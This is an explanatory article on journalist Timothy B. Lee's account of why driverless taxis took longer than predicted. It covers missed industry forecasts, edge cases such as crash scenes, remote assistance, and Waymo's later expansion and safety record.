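# Timothy B. Lee on why self-driving cars took longer than predicted

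## What was predicted for self-driving cars, and what happened instead?

Timothy B. Lee is an American technology journalist who has covered self-driving cars since the mid-2010s. Lee recounts in *About Me* that he finished a master's degree in computer science in 2010, returned to the technology site Ars Technica in 2017, and left in 2021 to write newsletters, first Full Stack Economics and then, from 2023, Understanding AI. He expected driverless taxis to spread soon after 2018, and he has written on and off since then about why they did not.

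Like Lee, many companies expected self-driving cars too soon. Between 2015 and 2018, car makers, ride-hailing firms and technology companies announced dates for their arrival, most of them between 2017 and 2021, and missed nearly all of them. The technology did eventually arrive. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* in 2026. Lee now treats the delay as a reason for caution about forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people do.

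### Who is responsible for the driving

People use "self-driving" for two different products. In driver assistance, software steers and brakes while a human driver stays responsible and must be ready to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, despite its name, was driver assistance throughout the years described here. A driverless car has no human in it who is responsible for the driving. So far, driverless cars have mainly been used as robotaxis, which passengers hail through an app.

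Companies developing driverless cars test them with a safety driver, an employee behind the wheel who takes over when the software fails. Safe Autonomy (2021), the engineer Philip Koopman's blog, describes the vehicle as doing the driving and the human as responsible for its safety. So a test car can complete a trip without anyone touching the wheel and still not be driverless. Much of the confusion in 2018 came from overlooking this.

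The industry uses a finer scale, set by the engineering body SAE International. Smith's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* lists its six levels: no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5). Lee does not find them very useful. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Self-Driving Cars*, a podcast interview from August 2024, he objected to level 3, where the car drives itself but hands control back when it meets a problem. A person who has turned round to help a child in the back seat cannot make a safe decision a moment later. He also thinks no car will fit level 5, which means being able to go anywhere, because every robotaxi company will have a service area, the mapped district where it offers rides. He compares this to gaps in mobile phone coverage, since nobody says a phone is not a real phone because it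 does not work in rural Alaska.

Lee would instead ask who gets sued after a crash, the driver or the company. The SAE standard also has a two-way split. ANSI, the American standards institute, points out that the driver does part or all of the driving at levels 0 to 2, and the system does all of it while engaged at levels 3 to 5. Lee's split differs mainly in having no place for level 3. Consumer Reports shares some of his unease and warns that the levels can give drivers "a false sense of understanding" of what their cars can do. Lee's question is more practical for reading company announcements because an outsider can usually answer it without knowing anything about the software.

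### The forecasts

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, made one of the most aggressive predictions. In December 2015 he expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years", Korosec reported in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (2015). Fifteen months earlier he had estimated five or six years. By autonomy he meant a car less likely to crash than a human driver, and he thought regulators would need at least another year. Google hoped to bring its own technology to market by 2020, according to the same article.

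In August 2016, Ford said it intended to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals carrying passengers in 2021, according to a press release reprinted in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016). Lee later described this as a plan to sell such cars, but Ford meant them for ride-hailing and ride-sharing fleets. A month later, Lyft's co-founder and president, John Zimmer, wrote in his essay *Lyft Co-Founder* that a fully autonomous fleet would provide most Lyft rides across the country within five years. Krisher, in *Exec* (2016), reported that Zimmer also predicted the end of personal car ownership.

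General Motors, which had bought the San Francisco startup Cruise in 2016, told investors in November 2017 that it would open a self-driving ride service in several big cities in 2019, two years ahead of Ford, as Jenkins reported in *GM Wants to Bring an Uber-Like Self-Driving Car Service to Big Cities* (2017). The cars would have no backup drivers. Rides would cost about $1.50 a mile at first and soon $1, compared with $2 or $3 for existing ride-hailing, according to Transport Topics' *General Motors Says Self-Driving Taxi Fleets Coming in 2019*. Some outsiders made bolder predictions than the companies. Vanian, in *Self-driving car companies hit the pandemic speed bump* (2020), recalled a financial analyst whose "conservative prediction" was 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020.

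In March 2018, Waymo announced that up to 20,000 Jaguar I-Pace cars would join its fleet in the first two years of their service, beginning in 2020, enough in theory for a million trips a day. On May 31, it added an order for up to 62,000 Chrysler Pacifica minivans. Both vehicle counts are in Korosec's *Waymo Has Ordered Way Mo' Self-Driving Chrysler Minivans* (2018).

Lee revisited most of these forecasts in two Understanding AI articles, *The death of self-driving cars is greatly exaggerated* (2023) and *On self driving, Waymo is playing chess while Tesla plays checkers* (2024). The outcomes below come from those articles.

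| Company and date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Had not started driverless testing by May 2024 |
| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume car without steering wheel or pedals in ride services in 2021 | No such car. Ford and Volkswagen announced the closure of their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Most rides in self-driving cars within five years | Ended its own self-driving effort in 2021 |
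| GM and Cruise, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in several big cities in 2019 | Driverless operations from 2021, paying passengers from 2022 |
| Waymo, March and May 2018 | Up to 82,000 vehicles | A few hundred in the commercial fleet in May 2024 |

### From the Uber crash to the exits

In March 2018, Waymo was carrying some pre-approved riders in the Phoenix suburbs with no test driver at the wheel. On March 18, in Tempe, also in the Phoenix area, a prototype Uber car with a safety driver aboard hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Uber drastically cut back its testing, and Lee thinks its self-driving division never really recovered.

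Lee calls the crash a turning point for the industry because the other companies resolved not to repeat Uber's mistake. As a precaution, a driverless car slows to a stop by default when it cannot determine whether it can proceed safely. If the situation does not clear, it requests remote help from staff in an operations centre. This approach made the cars safe but expansion slow. The crash may not have changed everyone's plans at once, though, since Waymo announced the Chrysler order more than ten weeks after Herzberg's death.

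That August the journalist Amir Efrati reported that Waymo's vans had trouble with many left turns across oncoming traffic, with merging into heavy traffic around Phoenix, and with telling apart people walking or cycling in groups. In 2016 Musk had promised that a Tesla would be able to drive itself across the country by the end of 2017. In 2018 he conceded that a general solution was "extremely difficult", according to Brown's *How Elon Musk, Waymo, and Uber All Over-Promised on Autonomous Driving*.

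Waymo opened its commercial taxi service, Waymo One, near Phoenix in December 2018. According to Bellis in *The hype cycle of autonomous vehicles*, Waymo had advertised the service as fully driverless and available to the public. But most rides still had a safety driver behind the wheel, and only a handpicked group of existing test customers could use it.

In July 2019, GM's Cruise gave up its target of launching self-driving cars commercially that year. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had already declined in April to repeat the target. White, in *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019* (2019), reported that the company wanted more testing and offered no new date. Axios' *GM's Cruise* (2019) described the delay more favorably, as GM keeping Barra's promise not to deploy the cars until it could prove them safer than a human driver.

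Waymo opened its first driverless service to the general public in October 2020, but only in a small part of the Phoenix suburbs. This met the date Google had given in 2015, though the service was smaller than predicted. According to Lee's 2022 Full Stack Economics article, *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster*, Waymo began tests with passengers in San Francisco in August 2021, again with safety drivers. In 2022, it began driverless testing there and expanded to downtown Phoenix.

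By then many competitors had quit. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, Lyft dropped out in 2021, and Argo AI shut down in 2022 despite backing from Ford and Volkswagen. The Conversation cites an estimate that investors had put more than $100 billion of venture capital into the technology by 2021. The press had also become pessimistic. Lee quotes a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who wrote in 2021 that self-driving cars "could be decades away" and a Bloomberg writer who said a year later that they were "going nowhere".

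### Lee's own forecast

Lee has openly acknowledged that he got this wrong. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025), he recalls being excited by the 2018 minivan order. He had begun covering self-driving cars more thoroughly in 2017 because he believed the technology was on the verge of large-scale commercial use.

Lee thought Waymo was sensible to start in the Phoenix area, where wide streets, few pedestrians and sunny weather made driving easier. It could earn some money and learn to run a taxi service there while it perfected the software. He expected that by 2022 Waymo would cover the whole Phoenix area and have expanded to other sprawling, sunny cities such as Dallas or Las Vegas. In 2023, when Waymo and Cruise were again promising rapid growth, he asked in Understanding AI whether "gullible journalists like me" were about to be disappointed a second time.

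Lee had started to revise his view well before that. At the end of 2018 he reviewed the year's events company by company for Ars Technica, and explained the change of mood with the "hype cycle", a model from the research firm Gartner. In this model, expectations for a new technology shoot up, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", and later recover to a more realistic level. In Bellis's summary, the article suggested that the field was now in the second phase, a pessimistic overreaction to earlier optimism. Jalopnik's *2018 Was A Hard Reality Check For Autonomous Cars* concluded that the cars would not be viable on a massive scale "for decades". Robohub, like Lee, considered the pessimism excessive, and called 2018 a year of much progress.

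Lee's evidence was smaller companies with more modest aims. Nuro had begun delivering groceries for the supermarket chain Kroger in vehicles with no room for a driver, Drive.ai was running shuttles in two Texas cities, and Voyage offered taxi rides in a large Florida retirement community. By keeping to low speeds and confined areas, such companies might operate without drivers and make a profit without the millions of test miles the big companies needed, and then improve with experience. Lee had admired Waymo for much the same strategy of starting in easy places, but he later doubted the strategy's economics.

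The hype cycle was a reasonable corrective to the mood of that December, but it is a weak forecasting tool. It describes how opinion tends to move, but not when it will recover. During the trough, people also can't use it to tell whether a technology is late or will never work.

### Why the evidence looked good

The vehicle orders were probably the most persuasive evidence, because buying tens of thousands of vehicles costs a company far more than announcing a launch date. Lee still thinks the orders were sincere, and told The Cognitive Revolution that Waymo believed it was close to a nationwide taxi service. If so, the orders were good evidence of what Waymo's managers expected, but much weaker evidence that they were right. The orders also committed the company to less than the headlines suggested. Both were for "up to" a stated number of vehicles, Waymo gave no date for completing the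 Chrysler order, and Fiat Chrysler had by then delivered 600 minivans.

People took launch dates more seriously when they came from firms with a reputation to protect. Jessica Caldwell, an analyst at the car-research company Edmunds, said in Transport Topics that large car makers are not usually so bullish, and contrasted GM's very specific short-term goal with the vague promises common elsewhere. GM's self-driving staff had grown from about 90 to about 1,200, and Cruise expected to reach a million miles of road testing a month by early 2018. Laura Schewel, who ran a transport-data firm, told Jenkins that the plan seemed realistic to her, and mentioned the immense investment. But headcount and mileage measure effort, and are little help in judging how often the software still made mistakes or how quickly the remaining mistakes could be fixed.

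Smooth demonstrations misled even specialists. Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, said in an interview quoted in Strange Cosmos' *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* that a faultless ride in a Google car around 2014 made him think the problem was nearly solved. Musk knew that demonstrations could mislead. He said "Demoware is easy; production software is hard" in the same conversation in which he promised full autonomy within two years.

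A good ride in a self-driving car proves little about its safety. Google's project reported that in 2016 its safety drivers had to take over about once every 5,000 miles. Lee suspects some cherry-picking, because the company decided afterwards which takeovers had mattered for safety. If the figure was accurate, a passenger on a ten-mile trip had a 1-in-500 chance of seeing a failure, and someone who took a hundred such trips had about an 82% chance of seeing none. At the same rate, a service giving a million five-mile rides a day would have had a thousand failures daily, with nobody at the wheel to deal with them.

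Waymo was already giving driverless rides in the spring of 2018, and these were better evidence than any demonstration with an engineer on board. But the riders were a selected group in quiet suburbs, and nine months later the company still wanted a safety driver on most of its commercial trips.

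## Why did it take longer, according to Lee?

Lee first looked for an explanation in the cost of running the service. By May 2021, seven months after opening its driverless service in a 50-square-mile part of the Phoenix suburbs, Waymo had neither enlarged the area nor announced a date for a second city. Lee, writing for Ars Technica, found this odd because Waymo trusted its cars in the suburb of Chandler, and nearby Gilbert and Mesa have much the same weather, roads and traffic. When members of a Reddit forum asked two Waymo employees what was preventing expansion, one replied that expanding safely took "a ton of work".

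Lee considered several possible costs. If the cars often got confused, Waymo would need a large remote staff, but a Waymo employee had said that each remote worker supported several cars. Roadside-assistance vans were a less obvious expense. Joel Johnson, a Phoenix-area student who had filmed dozens of his Waymo rides, often noticed a van following his car. Hardware was another possible expense, and on early prototypes it reportedly cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per car.

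Lee decided that cost alone could not be the reason. Waymo seemed to have only a few dozen cars in the driverless service, and running them must have cost very little compared with what its parent company, Alphabet, had already spent. Most of these costs would also fall as the service grew. With hundreds of cars, a van could cover a whole zone instead of following one car, and Waymo could order sensors in bulk. Lee also dismissed mapping as the reason. Waymo's cars need detailed 3-D maps, but its test fleet had already driven millions of miles around Phoenix, enough to cover every street many times.

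The remaining explanation was weak demand. Most households in Chandler own a car and parking is plentiful, so people rarely need a taxi. Waiting times were Waymo's biggest source of complaints, and shortening them meant putting more cars on the road, which would lose money without more riders. Tech Brew (2021) found some independent support for the demand explanation in August, when it spoke to about two dozen people in the service area. All had heard of Waymo and none had ridden in one. But almost none knew that the driverless service was open to the public, so poor publicity may have been part of the problem.

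Writing in Full Stack Economics in 2022, Lee extended the argument to San Francisco using two maps that a Reddit user had put side by side. One showed Waymo's test area, and the other showed where people took Uber and Lyft rides, according to a 2017 study. Most rides were in the dense northeast of the city, including downtown, but Waymo's test area left out downtown, where an ordinary ride-hailing company would have started. Lee thought the likely reason was that those districts have narrow streets full of pedestrians, cyclists and construction workers.

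Waymo could drive well in places where few people wanted a taxi, but the places with plenty of customers, such as city centres and airports, were too chaotic for its software. Lee had expected the easy places to bring in money while Waymo worked on the hard ones. The weak demand in the easy places also answers his question about Gilbert and Mesa, because expanding there would only have added more suburbs full of car owners.

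The trap explains why a working service stayed small, but it depends on a technical problem. If the software could have handled downtown San Francisco in 2021, weak demand in Chandler would hardly have mattered.

### The long tail

Lee gave his fullest account of the technical problem in his August 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He attributed the delay to edge cases, situations that differ from ordinary driving. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet meets them constantly, a problem engineers call the long tail.

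Lee started with Waymo's 2016 rate of about one disengagement, or takeover by a safety driver, every 5,000 miles. California requires companies to report disengagements, and Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) lists 124 in 635,868 miles of driving in the state. Failures at that rate are a minor nuisance when a safety driver is in the car, but a driverless car has to handle them alone.

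If Waymo had put all 62,000 of the minivans it ordered in 2018 on the road, and each had driven 100 miles a day (a figure assumed only to show the scale), the fleet would have covered 6.2 million miles a day. The table applies several rates to that distance, including Lee's rough guess that a car comes across police directing traffic at a crash scene once every 10,000 to 100,000 miles.

| Event | Rate | Events per day across the fleet |
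|---|---|---|
| Safety-related disengagement, 2016 | One per 5,000 miles | 1,240 |
| Disengagement, 2018 | One per 11,017 miles | About 560 |
| Crash scene, Lee's higher guess | One per 10,000 miles | 620 |
| Crash scene, Lee's lower guess | One per 100,000 miles | 62 |

Many of these 1,240 cars would have stopped rather than crashed after a disengagement. But the 2016 rate may understate how often a driverless car would need help, because Waymo itself judged which takeovers might matter for safety. It might not have counted a car that was merely stuck, though without a driver that car would have stranded its passenger.

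The trend was misleading as well. Waymo's disengagement rate had fallen from 0.8 per thousand miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016. If it had kept falling fourfold every year, it would have reached about one per 80,000 miles in 2018. Waymo (2019) reported the actual figure the following February as one per 11,017. The comparison is rough, because the mix of roads may have changed, but anyone who extrapolated from the 2016 report would have been too optimistic by a factor of about seven.

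Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, described the same pattern in March 2026 on John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint. He cited an engineering rule of thumb that each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes ten times more effort. Waymo's staff had apparently underestimated this. Former employees told Autoblog (2021) that in 2017 people at the company often talked of having solved "99% of the problem". One new hire heard that the fleet would be in nine cities within 18 months.

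### Why a crash scene is so hard

Lee's main example of an edge case is the crash scene. On an ordinary road, a car can follow stable rules, such as keeping to its lane and stopping at red lights. At a crash, a police officer may send traffic the wrong way down a street or through a red light, and other drivers stop behaving in their usual ways. The car has to work out what the officer wants. It also has to anticipate how others will respond to its moves, for instance whether pulling into a gap will trap a vehicle trying to get out. Lee calls this kind of anticipation counterfactual reasoning, and he thinks a car's skill at staying in its lane is little indication of whether it can do it.

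Software could learn this from examples, but few exist. If Lee's guess is right, all of Waymo's California driving in 2016 would have included between 6 and 64 such scenes, no two alike. A company could hire someone to play a police officer on a test track, but staging a realistic crash scene would be difficult and expensive because a real one can involve dozens of cars in more or less random positions.

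Tesla's customers drive millions of cars, but that may not solve the problem. Lee suspects that most owners switch the software off as they approach a crash, if only to avoid annoying the police. Tesla can then record what the human did, but it does not learn where its software would have gone wrong. A professional safety driver can let the software continue until it makes a mistake, then note why they took over.

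A reader of Understanding AI objected that Tesla could run its software in the background and compare its choices with those of thousands of human drivers, so that individual quirks would average out. Lee agreed that this would work for stop signs but did not see how it could work for an officer's gestures, since every example has a different officer and a different arrangement of cars. In the podcast he added that the harm from a bad choice may appear only seconds later, when the car is blocking everyone else. A recording of a human who chose differently would not show this.

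Simulation is the obvious way to get more examples, and Waymo was already using it in 2016. That year it turned each disengagement into hundreds and sometimes thousands of simulated variants, and drove more than a billion simulated miles. The shortage of real examples was therefore not quite as severe as the raw mileage suggests. But in its August 2026 list of lessons, Waymo reports that replaying recorded traffic is not enough, because the other vehicles don't respond to what the car does, so simulated drivers have to react to it. Lee saw much the same problem in Tesla's recordings, and Waymo's solution weakens his argument that a great many real miles are necessary.

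Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, raised another objection. He suspected that Google's Gemini model could already interpret a police officer's hand signals without special training. Two years later, Waymo was using a vision-language model trained with Gemini for this purpose, to give its driving software hints about what a scene means. But according to Waymo, such models are too slow to control a car in real time and have too little spatial awareness on their own. Labenz was right that general AI models would help with gestures, but interpreting them was only part of getting through the scene.

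### Stopping and asking for help

Driverless cars avoid many dangerous mistakes by stopping when unsure and calling for remote assistance. Waymo has said the staff who answer never steer the car. The car sends them a proposed plan, and they say whether it is safe.

In Lee's view, this suits the Phoenix suburbs, where speeds are low and there are few other cars to block. It could still cause problems there. In May 2021, Johnson posted a video of a ride in which his Waymo stopped at a row of traffic cones on a busy road and blocked it for 14 minutes, Autoblog reported. When a technician walked up to help, the car rolled away from him.

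In a crowded city, a cautious self-driving car constantly meets confusing situations, and if it stops for each one, it holds up the traffic behind it. Lee believes this is why Waymo and GM's Cruise avoided the densest parts of San Francisco at first.

Stopping on a freeway is dangerous. A car going 70 miles an hour needs a long distance to brake, and the car behind may hit it. If the software runs into trouble, it has to keep driving until the car reaches a shoulder or an exit, which might be half a mile, or about 26 seconds, away. Waymo therefore kept its passenger service off freeways for years, which made the service much less useful. In *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*, Lee (2025) recalled a 21-mile race across the Phoenix area in 2023. A Tesla with a human supervising took the freeway and arrived in about 26 minutes, while the Waymo took nearly 55.

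Three incidents in early 2023, which Lee collected in Understanding AI, involved emergency workers or their equipment:

- In January, a Cruise car drove into an area where San Francisco firefighters were at work. They could not keep it off their hoses until they had smashed one of its front windows.
- In February, a police officer lit a flare in front of a Waymo to stop it running over a hose, and shouted at it to stay.
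- In March, after a storm brought down trees and power lines, a Cruise car drove through yellow caution tape and ended up with it wrapped around its roof sensors.

Lee thought that none of these had seriously endangered anyone, and that the companies would learn from them. That was perhaps too relaxed. He acknowledged in the 2024 interview that an overcautious car could indirectly cause harm by blocking a fire engine. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo and drive it out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building.

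Lee touched on another weakness of the strategy when he mentioned that Cruise cars had stopped in the road after losing their network connection. Remote assistance works best when cars need help at different times. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up and added to the congestion. Stanford CIS, which quotes Waymo's explanation, noted that some robotaxis were blocking one another.

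Lee chose his example well, because emergency scenes were still causing trouble in 2026. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported that the federal road-safety regulator had identified a "pattern" of such interference. In November, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic, according to *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026). Yet by then Waymo had grown enormously. Evidently it could expand without mastering emergency scenes, as long as its failures were rare enough for cities and passengers to tolerate. This is consistent with Lee's statement that Waymo had come to handle "enough" edge cases to be viable.

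### How much of this is inference

Lee told The Cognitive Revolution that the reason for the delay was "not totally clear to me". The disengagement rates, the incidents and the maps of where Waymo operated are public, but he had to infer how they affected Waymo's decisions. In 2022 he wrote that the company had not explained its slow expansion and that he suspected the economics were the reason. His explanation of why Waymo avoided freeways also began as a suspicion, and his figure for crash scenes is a guess.

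Dolgov's interview supports several of these inferences. He called Chandler a fairly easy place to drive, and said that freeways have their own long tail of rare situations, with far worse consequences because of the speed. He also agreed that a ride-hailing service needs enough trips in an area to be worth running, although he was talking about remote places, not Phoenix.

Dolgov also suggested a reason for the standstill that Lee had not considered in 2021. The Chandler minivans ran on Waymo's fourth-generation system, which the company used mainly to learn how to build and operate a complete service. For the fifth generation, Waymo gathered data from across the country, aimed at the hardest parts of San Francisco and Phoenix, and made AI the core of the software. Dolgov called this "the big discontinuous jump". If he is right, Waymo had little reason to spread the minivans across more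 suburbs, regardless of demand for taxis there, because it was about to replace their software.

Lee tends to describe Waymo as working through a long list of strange situations. He knew that its older software had relied heavily on hand-written rules, but he did not present that as a cause of the delay. Dolgov, however, thinks a successful Waymo was impossible in 2015 because the necessary advances, mainly in AI, had not yet happened. On that view, Waymo needed better methods to handle some of the edge cases, and more test driving with the old methods would not have been enough.

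In its August 2026 lessons, Waymo agrees with Dolgov about the software. Early systems used separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, and the combination became unmaintainable as it grew. Waymo also makes an argument close to Lee's about training data. It calls improving driver assistance until it becomes driverless a "false summit", because a supervising human can smooth over situations the software needs to face. The lessons do not mention suburban taxi demand.

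Waymo has an interest in this argument. Srikanth Thirumalai, who wrote the lessons and is in charge of the software in Waymo's cars, told Axios that the company wanted to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest head start.

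Former employees told Autoblog that Waymo struggled to build the cars, an explanation missing from Lee's account. Its engineers had to take finished vehicles apart and reassemble them by hand, and one misplaced wire could delay them by days. Waymo denied that it was short of vehicles. One former employee said the factory was aiming for five to ten cars a day in 2021, a figure Waymo disputes. Manufacturing trouble might have ruled out a fleet of 82,000, but it does not explain why the company was using only a few dozen driverless cars in Chandler.

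Lee did not think regulation was the main obstacle. Waymo bought cars that already met federal standards and added its own equipment. California had allowed it to operate down the peninsula south of San Francisco months before the 2024 interview, but it had not yet started there. In Texas almost anyone could run driverless cars, but no company had launched a large network. This is good evidence that regulation was not the main cause of the delay, since a company held back mainly by regulators would have expanded quickly in places that allowed it to operate.

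Regulation mattered more once Waymo had a service it could expand. Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026) reported that New York and Washington, D.C., still required a human operator behind the wheel. In July 2026, a late decision by a California agency was keeping Waymo out of parts of the state and preventing it from charging for rides in its newest vehicle, according to Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026).

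## How did Waymo grow, and how good were Lee's later forecasts?

By June 2023 much of the press had written off self-driving cars. Lee argued in Understanding AI that opinion had swung "too far in the pessimistic direction". He had been mistaken in 2018, but he thought this time was different because Waymo and GM's Cruise were already running driverless taxis for paying customers, and so knew much better what expansion would take. Joel Johnson, the student who filmed his Waymo rides, also told him that the company's new Jaguars were "a huge leap" over the old minivans.

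Lee expected Waymo and Cruise to expand significantly over the next year or two, though he wasn't sure they would meet their own targets. GM had expected to spend $2 billion on Cruise in 2022, and Ford had just closed Argo AI. Lee feared that Waymo and Cruise would come under pressure to move into difficult places before their software was ready, and that their leaders would become overconfident, as Uber's had.

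### The end of Cruise

Something like this happened at Cruise within four months. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car braked, but she ended up underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

Regulators accused Cruise of showing them a video that left out the dragging. Cruise denied it, but Lee told The Cognitive Revolution that he was inclined to believe the regulators. When he had asked Cruise about an accusation that one of its cars had blocked an ambulance, the company showed him a video but refused to give him even a diagram to publish. California made Cruise stop its service there, and the company then suspended service in other states. Lee thought Cruise's technology had been behind Waymo's and that its chief executive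 had pushed too hard to prove the business could work. Cruise was testing with safety drivers again by August 2024, but GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

### From 10,000 trips a week to half a million

Waymo kept growing. The first three figures below come from Lee's *Waymo is growing exponentially* (2024), the next two from InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, and the last from Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

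| Date | Paid trips per week |
|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 |

In August 2024, Lee said Waymo had grown three- to fivefold in the past year and would be nationwide in five to ten years if it kept growing at that rate. Its growth has slowed since. Weekly trips took 19 months to grow from 100,000 to 500,000, and eight months later Waymo was still reporting more than half a million. If trips had tripled each year, the bottom of Lee's range, they would have reached 900,000 a week by August 2026.

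Waymo did better at opening in new cities. In July 2025 Lee named eight where it was in the early stages, and expected most to take a couple of years. By February 2026 it had opened in four: Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed in September 2026, bringing the total to 14, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). In October Waymo also added nearly 250 square miles to five areas it already served, as Lambert reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

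Waymo's fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in July 2025 to 3,000 in February 2026 and 4,000 in October. That was still about a twentieth of the 82,000 vehicles in the company's 2018 announcements. Waymo hoped to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, Stumpf reported in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. That meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. The company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026).

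### Costs and logistics

By August 2024 Lee thought Waymo's problems were "increasingly economics and logistics rather than technology". Waymo owns its cars and builds depots to charge, clean and repair them, so it cannot expand just by releasing new software. Lee pointed out that even Uber and Lyft, whose drivers bring their own cars, took a few years to spread across the country. He also worried that Google, used to high profit margins, might develop perfect technology and still spend 50% more than Uber would to run the same service.

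Remote assistance is one of these costs, and for years outsiders had to guess its size. In February 2026 Waymo disclosed that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any moment for its 3,000 cars, as Lee reported in Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. That is about 43 cars per worker.

The ratio matters because a robotaxi company saves money by not paying a driver for every car. Suppose a remote worker costs $40 an hour. A company with one worker per car would save little or nothing compared with an ordinary taxi, but with one for every 43 cars, remote assistance would cost about 93 cents per car per hour. At the same ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need fewer than 500 people on duty. The true ratio is somewhat less favourable, since some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any time, and the 70 workers do not include cleaners,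 mechanics or roadside crews.

In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) counted 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the state from July to September, or about one every 206 miles. Waymo's safety-related disengagements were far less frequent even in 2016, because a car can need advice without being in danger. The rate of remote-assistance stops was the same as in the previous quarter, so the cars had not become more independent.

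Empty driving may be a bigger expense. Cars had no passenger aboard for 47.9% of their California miles that quarter, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Total miles rose 18% while rides fell 3%. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or Waymo may have been preparing new areas, but the data are not enough to tell which. Either explanation would fit Lee's view that the hard part had become running a taxi business.

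### Freeways

Lee expected Waymo to grow very fast only once it could use freeways. When he compared each of his Waymo rides in San Francisco with the same ride on Lyft, Waymo was always five or ten minutes slower and slightly more expensive. He thought the service could not make a profit until this changed. In August 2024 he hoped freeway rides for customers were a few months away. They began in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and Lee wrote that they turned Waymo "from a novelty to a serious rival to Uber and Lyft".

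This was premature. In May 2026 Waymo halted freeway rides nationwide after some of its cars drove into construction zones, and it began gradually restoring them in late July. On November 5, three Waymos drove into a section of U.S. Route 101 south of San Francisco that was closed for construction. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. The department also cited the car that had tried to get around police holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, though it kept testing with specialists behind the wheel. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

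The first pause was a rough test of Lee's argument about demand. Hubbard calculates that Waymo gave about 315,000 rides a week in California in June, 288,000 in July and August, and 357,000 in September, when freeway rides were returning. The timing fits Lee's argument, although other things also changed over the summer. But the ban counts against his 2024 view that technology was becoming less of a constraint. Construction zones are the kind of edge case he had described in the same month, and in November 2026 they were again limiting where Waymo could drive.

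### Is Waymo safer than human drivers?

Waymo produces the best-known safety figures itself. It found that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

Waymo gets such figures by estimating how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the areas where it operates, then comparing that with the number of crashes its own cars had, whoever was at fault. In a 2025 example from Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, human drivers would have had an estimated 159 crashes that set off an airbag in 96 million miles, while Waymo had 34, or 79% fewer.

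Lee thinks the data on human drivers is the weak part of this comparison. A Waymo's sensors record every bump, and the company has to report crashes, but a person who scrapes a shopping cart just drives on. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, tried to correct for this using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then read the descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

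That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall advantage was much smaller in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%), and Waymo did slightly worse than people in Austin, where the sample was small. The study's data end before Waymo's freeway service began, and the mileage figures come from Waymo.

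Lee and his newsletter also checked the company's figures by reading its reports of crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag:

- Lee looked at 38 crashes between July 2024 and February 2025 and found one that was unquestionably Waymo's fault, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo robotaxis drive better than humans* (2025).
- Of 45 crashes in the next six months, 41 involved a driving mistake, and in 37 of those the mistake was mostly or entirely someone else's. In another crash, one of the Waymo's front wheels came off.
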